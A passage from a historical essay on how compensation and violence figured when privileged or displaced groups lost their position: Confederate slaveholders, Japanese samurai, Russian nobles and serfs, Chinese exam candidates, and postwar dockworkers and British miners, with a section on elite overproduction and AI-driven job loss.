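Slaveholders may have differed from their neighbours in other ways that made them more willing to fight, so Hall and colleagues used a land lottery. In 1832 Georgia seized land from the Cherokee Nation and gave it to white citizens in lots of about 160 acres. Officials drew a name from one drum and a plot from another, so chance alone decided who won. Many winners sold their land at once to richer buyers.

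Because no list of losers survives, the study searched the 1850 census for men who would have been entitled to two draws, and counted those missing from the list of winners as losers. This gave 13,414 households. Eighteen years after the lottery, winners owned 0.94 more slaves on average than losers, but not much more land. Winners' households sent about 0.3 more men to the Confederate army. Winners also had slightly more sons, but the share of their households' men who served was still about six percentage points higher.

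When Hall and colleagues compare only families with the same surname, which removes some differences in background, the effect falls by about half, to between 0.16 and 0.20 soldiers, although they describe the results as roughly unchanged. The smaller effect is still statistically significant. The lottery shows only that winning made families more likely to fight, not why. It is reasonable to infer that they fought because of the slaves they bought, since most of the new wealth went into slaves.

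If the inference is right, wealth can make people more or less likely to fight, depending on what they invest it in. Unlike English landowners with coal or city property, white Southerners tended to put spare money into slaves, so the richer they became, the more they stood to lose from abolition.

Local pressure seems to be part of the reason so many slaveholders risked death when they could have left the fighting to others. Concern for their property does not explain that choice. The enlistment rates of slaveholders and non-slaveholders were closely correlated across counties (0.82). Communities held parades for departing soldiers and punished men who stayed behind, and a prominent family would have found it hard to keep its sons at home. Slaveholders had also done most to bring the war about. Delegates who wanted to secede at once owned more slaves, on average, than delegates who wanted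 to wait.

### Violence after the defeat

The Confederacy surrendered in 1865, and the Fourteenth Amendment later barred federal and state governments from compensating former slaveholders. The slaveholders kept most of their land. During Reconstruction, Congress gave Black men in the South the vote, and Black voters helped elect Republican governments across the region.

White Southerners attacked these governments and the people who supported them. The Ku Klux Klan, which Confederate veterans founded in Tennessee, whipped and murdered Black voters, officials and teachers, along with some white Republicans. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, a white force killed between 60 and 150 Black men after a disputed election. The following year, several thousand armed members of the White League briefly overthrew Louisiana's government after street fighting in New Orleans. In total, white attackers killed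 at least two thousand people, and probably far more.

This violence achieved more than the war had. President Grant broke the first Klan in 1871 and 1872 with troops and mass arrests, but white resistance outlasted Northern voters' willingness to pay for soldiers in the South. By 1877 white Democrats, many of them former Confederates, again controlled all eleven states. They could not restore slavery, but they recovered most of their power over Black labour and later took the vote away from Black men.

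Paying the slaveholders would probably not have prevented these attacks. Many of the attackers had never owned a slave and would have received nothing, and they were fighting over who would vote, hold office and set the terms of work.

### The samurai exchange their stipends for bonds

Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who had spent two centuries of peace mostly as salaried officials. They served some 250 to 300 local lords, the daimyo, under a military ruler called the shogun. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, lower-ranking samurai, chiefly from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor. The new government, whose leaders were samurai themselves, then began abolishing the samurai class.

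The lords lost their domains first. The government dissolved the domains in 1871, after assembling an army in case the lords resisted, and none of them did. They kept their private fortunes and received pensions and noble titles, which made giving up an indebted domain a good bargain. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada 2021) explains that they were also glad to be rid of their debts. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years'.

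The ordinary samurai were harder to deal with. They made up about 400,000 households, and their stipends took more than 30 per cent of the state's spending. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes how the government moved in stages. It opened farming and trade to samurai in 1872 and ended their monopoly on military service by introducing conscription in 1873. At the end of 1873 it offered those with small stipends a lump sum worth six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, and 94,656 of them accepted over the next three years.

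In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and converted every remaining stipend into a bond, on a scale that was harsher on larger incomes. Multiplying the bond's size, in years of stipend, by its interest rate gives the share of his old income that a samurai kept. *The Samurai Bond*, by Basco and Tang, includes the full scale.

| Old stipend, yen a year | Bond, in years of stipend | Interest | Share of income left | Share lost |
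|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 450 to 500 | 9 | 6% | 54% | 46% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% | 34% |
| Below 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% | 2% |

A lord with a stipend of 70,000 yen a year received a 350,000-yen bond that paid 17,500 yen a year. A samurai with a stipend of 24 yen received a 336-yen bond that paid about 23.50. The samurai's nominal income barely fell, but at the Tokyo prices of the early 1870s his interest would have bought about four *koku* of rice, each roughly enough to feed one person for a year, with nothing left for rent or clothes. Earlier reforms had already cut many stipends, and high inflation soon reduced what the interest could buy.

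Four major revolts broke out within a year. The largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, in which more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution. The fighting lasted from February to September and killed more than 12,000 people in total before the government's conscript army won. The rebellion counts as a civil war on the scale used for the other cases.

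The size of the loss does not predict who fought. The lords lost the largest share of their income and did not rebel. Compensation was high in Satsuma, where samurai did rebel. Its prefecture, Kagoshima, received 13.1 million yen in bonds, more than anywhere except Tokyo. Per inhabitant, this was nearly three times the national average. The payments were that high mainly because so many samurai lived there, which would also have made it easier to raise an army.

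Satsuma had other advantages for a rebel. Saigō had left the government in 1873 after a quarrel over Korea policy and returned home, where his followers ran a network of military schools. The province kept its own officials and arsenal. When the government tried to remove the weapons in early 1877, students seized them and the rebellion began. Samurai all over Japan had lost their stipends, so the rebellion fits Tilly's emphasis on organisation better than a theory based on lost income.

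### Why most samurai stayed at home

If each rebel in Satsuma came from a different household, about one samurai household in thirteen sent someone to fight. Yamada attributes the restraint of the rest to "elite redeployment". The government gave work to the samurai with the most skill or money, which left the others without the people most likely to lead a revolt.

About 30 per cent of former samurai found jobs in the new state, and at first they held nearly 80 per cent of its posts. Others became teachers, often in schools they had opened. The government also lent former samurai money to start businesses. One survey of 342 of these ventures found that only 46 per cent had clearly good results, but even failing ones, such as silk farms, could keep their owners occupied for a few years.

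Samurai also used their bonds to found banks. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and samurai and nobles supplied about three-quarters of the capital. Basco and Tang point out that only 27 per cent of the bonds, by value, went into these banks, and many samurai lost theirs in bad investments. Still, anyone who held a bond had a reason to want the government to survive, since successful rebels might not have paid the interest.

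Some samurai wanted the reform. Abei Iwane, a former official from a domain that had fought the new regime, wrote angrily to his governor in January 1874 because local officials would not let him give up his stipend. He thought unearned income was unfair to everyone else and bad for the samurai. Sakeda and Akita estimate that between 10 and 20 per cent of samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends at that time.

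The samurai who stayed out of the revolts had reasons besides money. Samurai had served separate domains and had little practice acting together, so the revolts came one after another and the army could put down each in turn. The government had also strengthened the army before it announced the conversion. Yamada's explanation is plausible, but Yamada does not show that samurai with state jobs or loans were less likely to rebel than similar samurai without them. Comparing domains that received many such jobs with domains that received few could help test this.

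We also can't separate the effect of losing income from that of losing rank, because the government ended the stipends and banned samurai from wearing swords in public in the same year. The bonds could replace part of a samurai's income, but they did nothing for those who resented becoming commoners. Jobs as officials or teachers restored some of that lost standing, and may have done more than the bonds to keep the peace.

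### Russia's nobles write the terms

Russian serfs were peasants bound to a noble's land. They owed labour or payments to the owner, who could flog them, sell them or exile them to Siberia. Serfdom was still profitable for landowners in the 1850s. Tsar Alexander II decided to end it after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, partly because he feared a peasant revolution. He told the Moscow nobility in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below.

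Nobles had used force against a tsar before. In 1801 officers murdered Paul I, who had angered the nobility partly by trying to guarantee serfs a minimum of land. But a palace coup could remove a tsar without protecting serfdom. The nobles depended on the tsar's army to control the peasants, so a war against him would have left them facing both the army and the peasants.

They could also protect themselves better by influencing the law while officials were drafting it. Conservative nobles could not stop Alexander from freeing the serfs or make him free them without land, but they got the land allotments reduced in most of the fertile provinces. The manifesto of February 1861 gave serfs their personal freedom at once. To own the fields they farmed, they usually had to buy them from their former masters, who could refuse to sell. The state paid the nobles most of the price in bonds, minus any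 debts they owed to state banks, and the peasants repaid the state over 49 years.

The law left each landowner to draw up a charter setting out which fields the peasants could use and what they owed for them, because the Russian state had too few officials and surveyors to do this. Many nobles used the charters to cut back the peasants' fields, move the peasants to worse land and keep the best soil. Arbitrators were supposed to prevent abuses, but they were nobles too, and neighbours shunned, denounced or sometimes assaulted those who took the peasants' side. One arbitrator, Leo Tolstoy, wrote that the local landowners wanted to thrash him. By the start of 1863 about 73,000 charters were in force, and peasants had refused to sign around half of them.

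Some nobles did rebel in 1863, when Polish nobles helped lead a rising for national independence in the Russian Empire's western provinces. The tsar's government crushed it and then gave the former serfs there more land on easier terms, at the nobles' expense, so nobles elsewhere could see what they stood to lose by rebelling.

### Revolt by the people who had been freed

Alexander meant emancipation to prevent unrest. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, examined whether it did, using a chronicle of peasant protest that Soviet historians compiled from police files, ministry reports and other records. They coded each event from 1851 to 1871 and analysed 3,615 of them from 45 provinces.

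Slightly less than half of Russia's peasants lived on land belonging to the state or the royal family, and the reform of 1861 did not directly affect them. Finkel and colleagues used them as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. The table shows changes from the 1851–60 average, in events per province per year.

| Type of event and period | Serfs and former serfs | State and royal peasants |
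|---|---|---|
| Refusals, 1861–62 | +8.35 | −0.04 |
| Theft and violence, 1861–62 | +1.94 | −0.04 |
| Refusals, 1863–71 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Theft and violence, 1863–71 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

Refusals, in which peasants would not work, pay or accept the terms of their freedom, rose by 720 per cent among serfs, from a little over one a year in each province to more than nine. The estimated effect of the reform is about 8.4 more refusals per province per year. Theft and violence, which are counted together, roughly quadrupled. That category includes seizing land, burning manor houses and killing landlords, as well as unrest that the chronicle does not describe, so harm to people cannot be separated from harm to property. In most events, the peasants broke the law without attacking anyone.

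The main doubt concerns the records. The interior ministry reported to the tsar more often between 1858 and 1862, and Soviet historians may have looked hardest at the years around emancipation. Serfs also appear in the chronicle about eleven times as often as other peasants, so the two groups already differed greatly. But when the researchers started their comparison in 1858, the effect on refusals shrank by only about a fifth. When they used only one archive's files, mainly from the political police, the effect was smaller but still large. Reporting may exaggerate the rise, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

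The chronicle links 387 events in 1861 and 1862 to emancipation, and in 350 of them peasants were protesting against its terms. Such events were more common in provinces with fertile soil, where both nobles and peasants had more reason to want the land. Finkel and colleagues conclude that the nobles, who had the most to lose from the reform, controlled how it worked in practice.

They also think the reform raised expectations. Many peasants believed that the tsar was on their side and that nobles were hiding the real manifesto. Some expected a second, more generous liberation, and Alexander himself had to deny that one was coming. The evidence for this is weaker, because nobody recorded what most peasants expected, and the records of only 63 events between 1861 and 1863 mention a second liberation. Self-interest may explain much of the unrest without raised expectations. The charters would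 fix a village's land and payments for years, so peasants had reason to resist while the landlord was still writing them. The sharp fall in unrest after 1862, when most of the charters were in force, fits this explanation, but it also fits the army's success in suppressing the protests.

The mechanism may be more general. *The Tocqueville Paradox* (Finkel and Gehlbach 2018) models a reform that local elites have to carry out, and assumes that people judge the result against what the government promised. In the model, a more ambitious promise makes the elites concede more but raises expectations even more, so rebellion becomes more likely even though people are better off. A later book, *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* (Finkel and Gehlbach 2020), applies the argument to the Ottoman Empire, ancient Rome, revolutionary France and Latin America.

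Russia alone cannot show how often reform fails to reduce unrest. The researchers picked it as a case in which reform ought to have worked, so the result is a strong counterexample to the idea that concessions always calm people. Prussia and Austria also freed their serfs in the nineteenth century, but more gradually, and their peasants were better off to start with.

### What compensation bought

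The four groups differed in who paid for their losses as well as in how they behaved.

| Group | Who bore the cost of compensation | Prospects in a war | Most violent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| British slaveholders | Taxpayers, and freed people through unpaid work | Almost none | Destruction of chapels, before the Act |
| Southern slaveholders | Nobody; they received none | Good enough to try | Civil war, then killings |
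| Samurai | The Japanese state | Poor | Civil war, by a minority |
| Russian nobles | Mostly the former serfs | Poor | A few assaults, outside the Polish rising |

These cases are too few to separate the effect of compensation from the effect of military weakness. The Southern slaveholders were the only class that fought as a whole, and the only one that received nothing. But they were also the only one with a good chance of winning, and they went to war before anyone had made them an offer. The West Indian planters were so weak that they might have submitted for less than £20 million, and if they had been as strong as the Confederacy, that sum might not have been enough.

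Some effects of the payments are easier to see. They gave colonial legislatures a reason to pass abolition laws, and they gave samurai some capital and a stake in the new regime. They worked best on people who had another source of income, such as an absentee planter with investments in London or a samurai who could become an official. They had little effect on people who cared mainly about rank or ruling others, and Delaware's slaveholders refused to sell even at a reasonable price.

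Compensation can also shift the conflict to another group. Russia's former serfs were paying for the settlement, so the nobles had little reason to revolt, but the former serfs resisted it. Irish land purchase avoided this because the Treasury's subsidy gave tenants as well as landlords a reason to accept the sale.

In each of these transitions, many of the people who fought or died did not belong to the class losing its privileges. Enslaved Jamaicans revolted before Parliament freed them, and most Confederate soldiers were farmers who owned no slaves. In Russia, the tsar sent more than 80 regiments against the peasants he had just freed, so emancipation was largely peaceful only on the nobles' side.

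## What happens when educated people lose their route to a career?

In September 1905 the Chinese government abolished the civil service examination, which dated from AD 605 and had long been the main way into the country's elite. At least two million men used to enter each round. Most of them had spent years preparing for high positions they did not yet hold, so they lost a prospect, whereas the samurai, slaveholders and landlords stood to lose what they already had. Six years after the abolition, a revolution ended the Qing dynasty and more than 2,000 years of imperial rule.

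### A fixed number of passes

The exam had three levels. Candidates for the lowest gathered twice every three years in the capital of their prefecture, the administrative unit below a province, to write about the Confucian classics. A man who passed joined the gentry. He was exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and he could earn a living by teaching, managing local affairs or assisting an official. If he passed the higher exams, he could become an official himself.

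Almost any man who could afford the years of study could take the exam as often as he liked, and clans often paid for promising boys from poor families. Only about 30,000 candidates, or 1.5 per cent, passed each round, but at that rate someone who entered ten times had about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once.

The government limited the number of passes in each prefecture. It set these quotas in 1724 and revised them only during and after the Taiping Rebellion, the civil war that began in 1851. It did not try to match the quotas closely to population. Each county usually got one of a few standard numbers, such as 8, 12, 15 or 20, so a man's chances depended a good deal on where he lived.

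In January 1904 China's Qing court approved a plan to phase out the civil service exam over ten years. Then Japan defeated Russia, reformers gave Japan's schools much of the credit, and on 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi ended the exam at every level. Candidates lost the decade they might have had to make a last attempt or retrain. The government admitted that it had too few modern schools and teachers to replace the old system. It now favoured people who had studied abroad, which few commoners could afford.

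### Where the revolutionaries came from

*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) uses the quotas to test whether abolishing the exams helped bring down the dynasty. If it did, support for revolution should have risen most in the prefectures with the most passes per inhabitant, because people there had lost the best chances.

They collected the names of 1,277 revolutionaries who joined six underground organisations between 1900 and 1906, mostly from membership rosters that came to light after the revolution. For each of 262 prefectures, they recorded whether anyone from there joined each year. They then used difference-in-differences to compare prefectures with higher and lower quotas before and after abolition.

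In an earlier draft of *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2015), Bai and Jia report that a quota per head one standard deviation higher, or roughly double, raised the chance of having a new revolutionary by 7.7 percentage points after abolition. That is an increase of about 48 per cent on the average chance of 16 per cent. The corresponding estimates in their *Supplement to “Elite Recruitment and Political Stability”* (2016), which accompanied the published article, work out at between 7.1 and 8.3 points.

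The supplement also gives yearly estimates relative to 1900. A doubled quota barely changed the chance of a new revolutionary in 1901, 1902 or 1904, and had a small, uncertain effect in 1903. It raised that chance by 11 percentage points in 1905 and about 9 in 1906, although the 1906 estimate is no longer statistically significant once Bai and Jia add all their controls.

The timing could also reflect the official founding of the Revolutionary Alliance, the largest of the six organisations, in August 1905. Within a few weeks, people had both a new grievance and a new group to join. Using exact joining dates for the Alliance's members, Bai and Jia found that quotas predicted who joined after 2 September but not who joined in July and August. Two months is a short period to judge by, but the records for Guangdong province go back to 1894, and there too quotas had no clear effect until 1905.

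Bai and Jia used the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christianity, to test whether high-quota prefectures were simply more rebellious or more nationalist. Esherick (1988) describes the Boxers who besieged the foreign legations in Beijing as peasant youths from northern villages, people with little stake in the exam. If high-quota prefectures had a general taste for revolt, they should have produced more Boxers, but they did not, even when Bai and Jia looked only at the north. This placebo test, which looks for an effect where the proposed cause could not have produced one, makes a general taste for revolt an unlikely explanation. It is less useful for ruling out the possibility that high-quota prefectures had more politically minded students, since those students would not have joined the Boxers anyway.

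They also used rivers as an instrumental variable. County seats usually stood on rivers, and a typical county contained one or two small rivers, so prefectures with more small rivers tended to have more counties. Each county received a standard quota regardless of its population, which gave these prefectures more passes per head.

| Prefecture | Population | Small rivers | Counties | Total quota | Passes per million people |
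|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingzhou | 3.8 million | 21 | 11 | 195 | 51.3 |
| Xuzhou | 4.0 million | 18 | 8 | 167 | 41.8 |

The supplement's river estimates imply that doubling the quota raised the chance of a new revolutionary by about 17 points, more than twice the original figure. This is right only if small rivers affected revolution solely through the quota. Bai and Jia found no link between small rivers and transport, crops or floods and droughts, but those checks do not rule out an effect of the counties themselves. More counties meant more magistrates and county towns, which may have given revolutionaries more places to meet once they had begun to organise. The river estimates are better evidence that quotas mattered than they are of the size of the effect.

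These illegal organisations launched many small uprisings, but joining one was not itself violent. To measure violence, Bai and Jia used a Tokyo newspaper's map of the first uprisings of the 1911 revolution. Doubling the quota was associated with an increase of 5 percentage points in the chance of an uprising, compared with an average chance of 15 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the change in recruitment because it only compares places at one date.

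Abolishing the exam seems to have supplied a revolutionary movement with recruits and leaders, but very few candidates rebelled, as far as the rosters show. Even if all 1,277 revolutionaries had been preparing for the exam, they would have made up about one in 1,600 of the men who entered each round.

### Candidates or degree-holders?

A higher quota meant more disappointed candidates but also more men who had already passed. The men who had passed also had reason to be angry, because abolishing the exams devalued their degree and left them no higher exams to take. If the revolutionaries came from this group, China would be another case of an elite defending its position.

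Bai and Jia think the pattern fits would-be elites better than existing ones. If degree-holders had been rebelling over lost promotions, recruitment should have risen most where they had done best in the higher exams and in government. They counted the successful candidates in the national exam and the senior officials from each prefecture, but only the entry-level quota explained the rise. Existing elites could also adapt more easily, for example by sending their sons to study abroad and return with an equivalent title.

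The loss for commoners is visible in who qualified for high office. In 1904, prefectures with higher quotas produced clearly more of the newly qualified men. By 1907, when foreign study was the route to office, the link between quotas and newly qualified men was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

This evidence is about places, so it can't show which individuals joined. The median age in the Revolutionary Alliance was 24, about the same as the average age of men with the lowest degree, so some recruits may have recently earned that degree. Bai and Jia found biographies for 63 of the Alliance's leaders. Among those with only a traditional education, 12 joined the movement before 1905 and 20 joined afterwards. Among those with some modern schooling, 17 joined before and 14 after. This fits Bai and Jia's interpretation, but men with biographies are hardly typical.

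To explain how people who had lost no income could acquire a reason to rebel, Bai and Jia use a simple model in which a commoner joins a revolution if

*pλ*(*η₁* − *η₀*)(*w₁* − *w₀*) > cost of joining.

Here *w₁* − *w₀* is the extra income from an elite position, *η₀* is the chance of reaching one under the existing order and *η₁* is the chance after a revolution. The share of other people who join is *p*, and *λ* measures how easily people can act together. Suppose *pλ* is 0.5, the extra income is 100 and joining costs 3. If the chance is 14 per cent under the exam and 15 per cent after a revolution, the expected gain from joining is 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, so the commoner does not join. If abolishing the exam cuts *η₀* to 2 per cent, the expected gain rises to 6.5, and the commoner has reason to rebel despite being no poorer than before.

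The model also predicts that revolt will spread more where people can cooperate. Bai and Jia found that quotas had a smaller effect in prefectures where people spoke several dialects, which fits Tilly's view that grievances need organisation.

### How the gentry behaved

Most of the gentry could cause trouble without rebelling, because they collected the local surtaxes that paid for public works and services. Before 1905 the state supervised them, and a degree-holder caught in corruption could lose the right to compete for a higher degree. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Making of Bad Gentry* that the hope of a higher degree had kept these men fairly honest, and that abolishing the exams removed this incentive.

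Nobody recorded how corrupt each prefecture was, so Hao and colleagues counted protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. After China abolished the civil service exams, these protests increased more where the prospects of promotion had been better. The conflict thus moved to another group, as it did in Russia after the nobles drew up the terms of emancipation. But protests measure misconduct only indirectly, because people may have been protesting about taxes that honest gentry had to collect while China owed large indemnities to foreign powers. Taxes would explain the pattern only if they rose most in the same prefectures.

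One study's finding may also help explain the other's. If the gentry behaved worst in high-quota prefectures, ordinary people there may have turned to revolution because of the gentry rather than their own lost prospects. Bai and Jia considered one version of this explanation, that degree-holders stopped providing relief and irrigation. They reasoned that the damage would be greatest where droughts and floods were common, but found that weather did not explain revolutionary recruitment. Weather is only a rough guide to how much people depended on the gentry, so both explanations could be partly right.

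### Too many candidates for too few positions

Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist and looks for recurring patterns in history, has a more general theory of why educated people become dangerous. Elite overproduction occurs when far more people want elite positions than can get them. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites" and organise popular anger against the government. Turchin thinks ordinary people rarely make a revolution without such leaders, however badly their living standards fall. The theory builds on the work of Jack Goldstone, a political scientist who studies revolutions.

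China gives this theory mixed support. Candidates outnumbered passes by more than sixty to one, yet the exam system lasted for centuries, presumably in part because those who failed could try again. However, Hong Xiuquan repeatedly failed the entry-level exam before leading the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions of people. The quotas began to predict revolutionary recruitment only in 1905, when the chance of success disappeared, although candidates had become too numerous long before. This suggests that the number of disappointed people may matter less than whether they can still hope to succeed.

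In an essay written after ChatGPT's early success, Turchin applies the theory to AI. Engines reduced the number of American horses from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, and the horses had no power to resist. Workers without degrees had more power than horses, but not enough to protect their wages. AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise, so Turchin expects it to be more destabilising than earlier machines.

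Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. In 2020, about a quarter of the starting salaries reported by new law graduates were around $190,000, about half were around $60,000, and almost none were in between. Many graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin expects many in the lower group to fail in their ambitions, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He says societies in this position have usually had a revolution, a civil war or both.

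In *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), RAND Corporation researcher Timothy Heath extends the argument to AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. He cites Turchin and Goldstone's warning that about 75 per cent of past societies with both elite overproduction and falling living standards for the general population suffered some kind of political collapse.

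That percentage depends heavily on which societies are counted. A historian who already knows that a state collapsed will look hard for frustrated graduates in the decades before, and may never notice them in a state that survived. Geddes found this problem in studies of fast-growing economies. Turchin's list of lawyers who led revolutions or political upheavals, which includes Robespierre, Lenin, Castro, Lincoln and Gandhi, has the same fault. The list shows that lawyers often lead such movements, but not that a surplus of lawyers causes them. Lawyers could lead them because they know how to argue and organise, and Lincoln already had a successful practice.

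It is also hard to say who counts as an elite aspirant. Turchin writes about law graduates who want political office, while Heath includes the more than half of American graduates who are still underemployed ten years after leaving college. Under a definition that broad, most rich countries will count as overproducing elites. The Goldman Sachs figure is an estimate of the tasks AI could do, not of how many lawyers will lose their careers.

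One reader of Turchin's essay also objected that its data on lawyers' salaries were old. Turchin replied that newer figures still had two peaks, though the upper one was now smaller and at a higher salary. Another reader pointed out that the United States has no large generation of angry young people. Turchin agreed that the number in the most dangerous age group was falling, but did not think age was the most important cause. The same reader quoted Goldstone's later admission that he had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions. On this view, people in material distress will complain separately unless they share a story about who is to blame and what should replace them, and the number of law graduates does not show whether the graduates share one.

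### How a blocked career differs from a lost job

On most measures, a handloom weaver who lost wages was worse off than an exam candidate who lost the chance of a career. But four things can make a blocked career more likely to lead to an attack on the state.

First, a revolution can give candidates a new route to office. A new government has posts to fill, whereas destroying a power loom does not bring back the market for handwoven cloth. The new government can also favour its early supporters, which weakens the free-rider problem by giving people a reason to join. When China's first parliament met after the revolution, prefectures with higher exam quotas were better represented among its party members. Higher quotas did not tilt that membership towards the more radical Kuomintang over its moderate rivals, which suggests that many people wanted a place in politics more than a particular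 programme.

Would-be elites also have a clearer opponent than the weavers did. Weavers' wages fell gradually through the decisions of many employers, but one edict closed the exam to everybody on the same day. Liu Dapeng, a village scholar in Shanxi province, heard the news in about a week. By December he was writing in his diary that students were joining new organisations, and he feared "disasters and calamities" would follow.

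These people are typically young and educated, so they have less to lose by taking risks and are better able to write, recruit and lead. Governments also struggle to compensate them. Japan could calculate a samurai's bond from his old stipend, but a candidate has no income to replace. Their relative deprivation, in Gurr's sense, is also partly about rank.

These differences also limit the comparison with AI. China still needed officials after 1905 and had only changed how it chose them, so a revolution could reopen the route. If AI does the work of junior lawyers, a new government could reopen their route only by banning its use or creating unnecessary jobs. Professions may also shrink through thousands of separate decisions not to hire, rather than a single edict that people could blame. In that case, graduates would be closer to the weavers' position than Turchin's argument implies, though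 they would have better connections.

Heath discusses two ways for governments to reduce the danger. They can restrict access to academic schooling so that fewer people aim for professional careers, as China has done, though many parents there have fiercely resisted. They can also employ surplus graduates, as Japan did with many samurai. But the samurai were a hereditary class that outsiders couldn't join, and Heath points out that funding jobs for graduates today could encourage still more people to compete for them.

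## Why has job loss in rich democracies since 1945 led to votes more often than violence?

Unlike the handloom weavers, most workers who have lost their jobs in rich democracies since 1945 could vote, join a legal union and draw unemployment pay. Shipping containers, computers, robots and imports have eliminated millions of jobs, but the workers who lost them have very rarely killed anyone over it.

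Many displaced workers resisted by means other than violence. American dockworkers accepted the machines in exchange for payment, British miners struck for a year and lost, and American telephone operators mostly left their jobs without resisting. These groups differed most in how much trouble they could cause by stopping work.

### Dockworkers sell their work rules

In the 1950s, a gang loading a ship on the American West Coast customarily had eight men at each hatch, four of whom rested while the other four worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). Many loads could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union defended these rules, and it could close almost every port on the coast. By the late 1950s, according to Carlsson's critical history *Mechanization on the Waterfront*,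 its leaders thought they could delay mechanization but not stop it.

In October 1960 the union made a deal with the employers, set out in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could bring in machines, heavier loads and smaller gangs. In return they would contribute $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already set aside, for a total of $29 million. The money paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a minimum weekly income for men who lost hours because of the changes. Employers could not lay anyone off because of automation.

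Such a deal raises the commitment problem, because once employers have their machines, they need fewer men and have less reason to keep paying them. The agreement put the money in a jointly controlled fund and sent disputes to an arbitrator. It also protected the employers, who could hold back up to $13,650, about a day's contributions, for each day the union stopped work in breach of the agreement. The union's strongest safeguard was that it could still close the ports once the contract ran out.

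The dockworkers got $29 million, a modest share of the gains. Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million during the contract, roughly seven times as much. More than a third of the workers voted against the deal. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the docks, objected that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from another. The income guarantee covered only "fully registered" men, and did not apply if work declined because trade was poor.

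For several years the guarantee was hardly needed. The Vietnam War kept the ports busy, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million left over. The union paid out most of that in bonuses of $1,200 a man, and the next contract dropped the guarantee. The peace of the early 1960s is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee kept the dockworkers quiet.

Containers then began to take away much more of the work. In July 1971 about 15,000 men walked out, closing the ports for 134 days in total in the longest American dock strike up to that time. *Mechanizing the Waterfront* (2024) attributes much of the anger to younger men who had never shared in the earlier deal. President Nixon got a court order that interrupted the strike, and later asked Congress to impose arbitration. The settlement, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, guaranteed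 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to the class below them. Carlsson thinks the strikers won little beyond the employers' first offer, but they recovered a guarantee the union had given up in 1966.

The contract covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973. If the two figures count the same jobs, employment fell by about 2 per cent a year, slowly enough for much of the decline to come through retirement. A version of the guarantee was still in place after terminals began to automate, and it covers people who lose work to new technology, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025).

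### The miners lose

The British miners also seemed to have great leverage. Their strikes of 1972 and 1974 had cut the country's electricity, and the second had helped bring down a government. According to Archives Hub's *Miners' Strike 1984-1985*, the state-owned National Coal Board announced on 6 March 1984 that it would close 20 pits and cut 20,000 jobs, many of them in places with no other large employer. Six days later Arthur Scargill, president of the National Union of Mineworkers, called a national strike.

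This time the government had stockpiled coal. Scargill had not held a national ballot, and most miners in Nottinghamshire, whose pits looked safer, went on working. The strikers therefore faced Olson's free-rider problem and had to persuade or force other miners to join them. Much of the violence was between strikers and the police who escorted working miners to the pits.

Police made about 11,000 arrests, mostly for public order offences, according to The Week's *Why the miners' strike was so important*. The courts sent only 150 to 200 people to prison, according to My Learning, a teaching site. At the Orgreave coking plant on 18 June, police with horses and truncheons charged the pickets and arrested 95 of them. South Yorkshire Police later paid compensation, and a public inquiry into the day's events began in 2026, according to the Morning Star's *Hundreds expected to demonstrate on the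 streets of Sheffield* (2026).

Strikers attacked people and property too. A dossier by the National Working Miners' Committee (1984), which opposed the strike, lists stones thrown at coaches carrying miners to work and an assault on lorry drivers at a coal depot in Cumbria. In November two strikers in South Wales dropped a concrete block from a bridge and killed David Wilkie, a taxi driver who was taking a miner to his pit. Counts of deaths in the strike range from six (Surf Wiki) to eight (*10 facts about the UK miners strike*), but they include pickets and other people whom no striker killed. Nearly all of the 142,000 miners involved used far less violence or none.

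The miners came close to winning in the autumn of 1984, when the union of pit supervisors voted to strike. A walkout by the supervisors would have shut every mine, but the Coal Board persuaded them not to strike. The miners returned to work in March 1985 without winning any concessions. Britain had 174 collieries in 1983 and six in 2009, and the last deep mine closed in 2015.

The miners did not revolt again. The Coal Board offered redundancy money, which gave each miner a personal reason to leave while the union was asking everyone to stay. Miners ignored a call for another strike in 1986, and many of those who found no other work lived on sickness benefits. But the coalfields still had votes, and in November 2026 Labour MPs from former mining areas were threatening Andy Burnham's government with its first Commons rebellion, over a delay in paying miners' pensions (Shone 2026, *‘Will it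 be settled before I die?’*).

### The telephone operators leave

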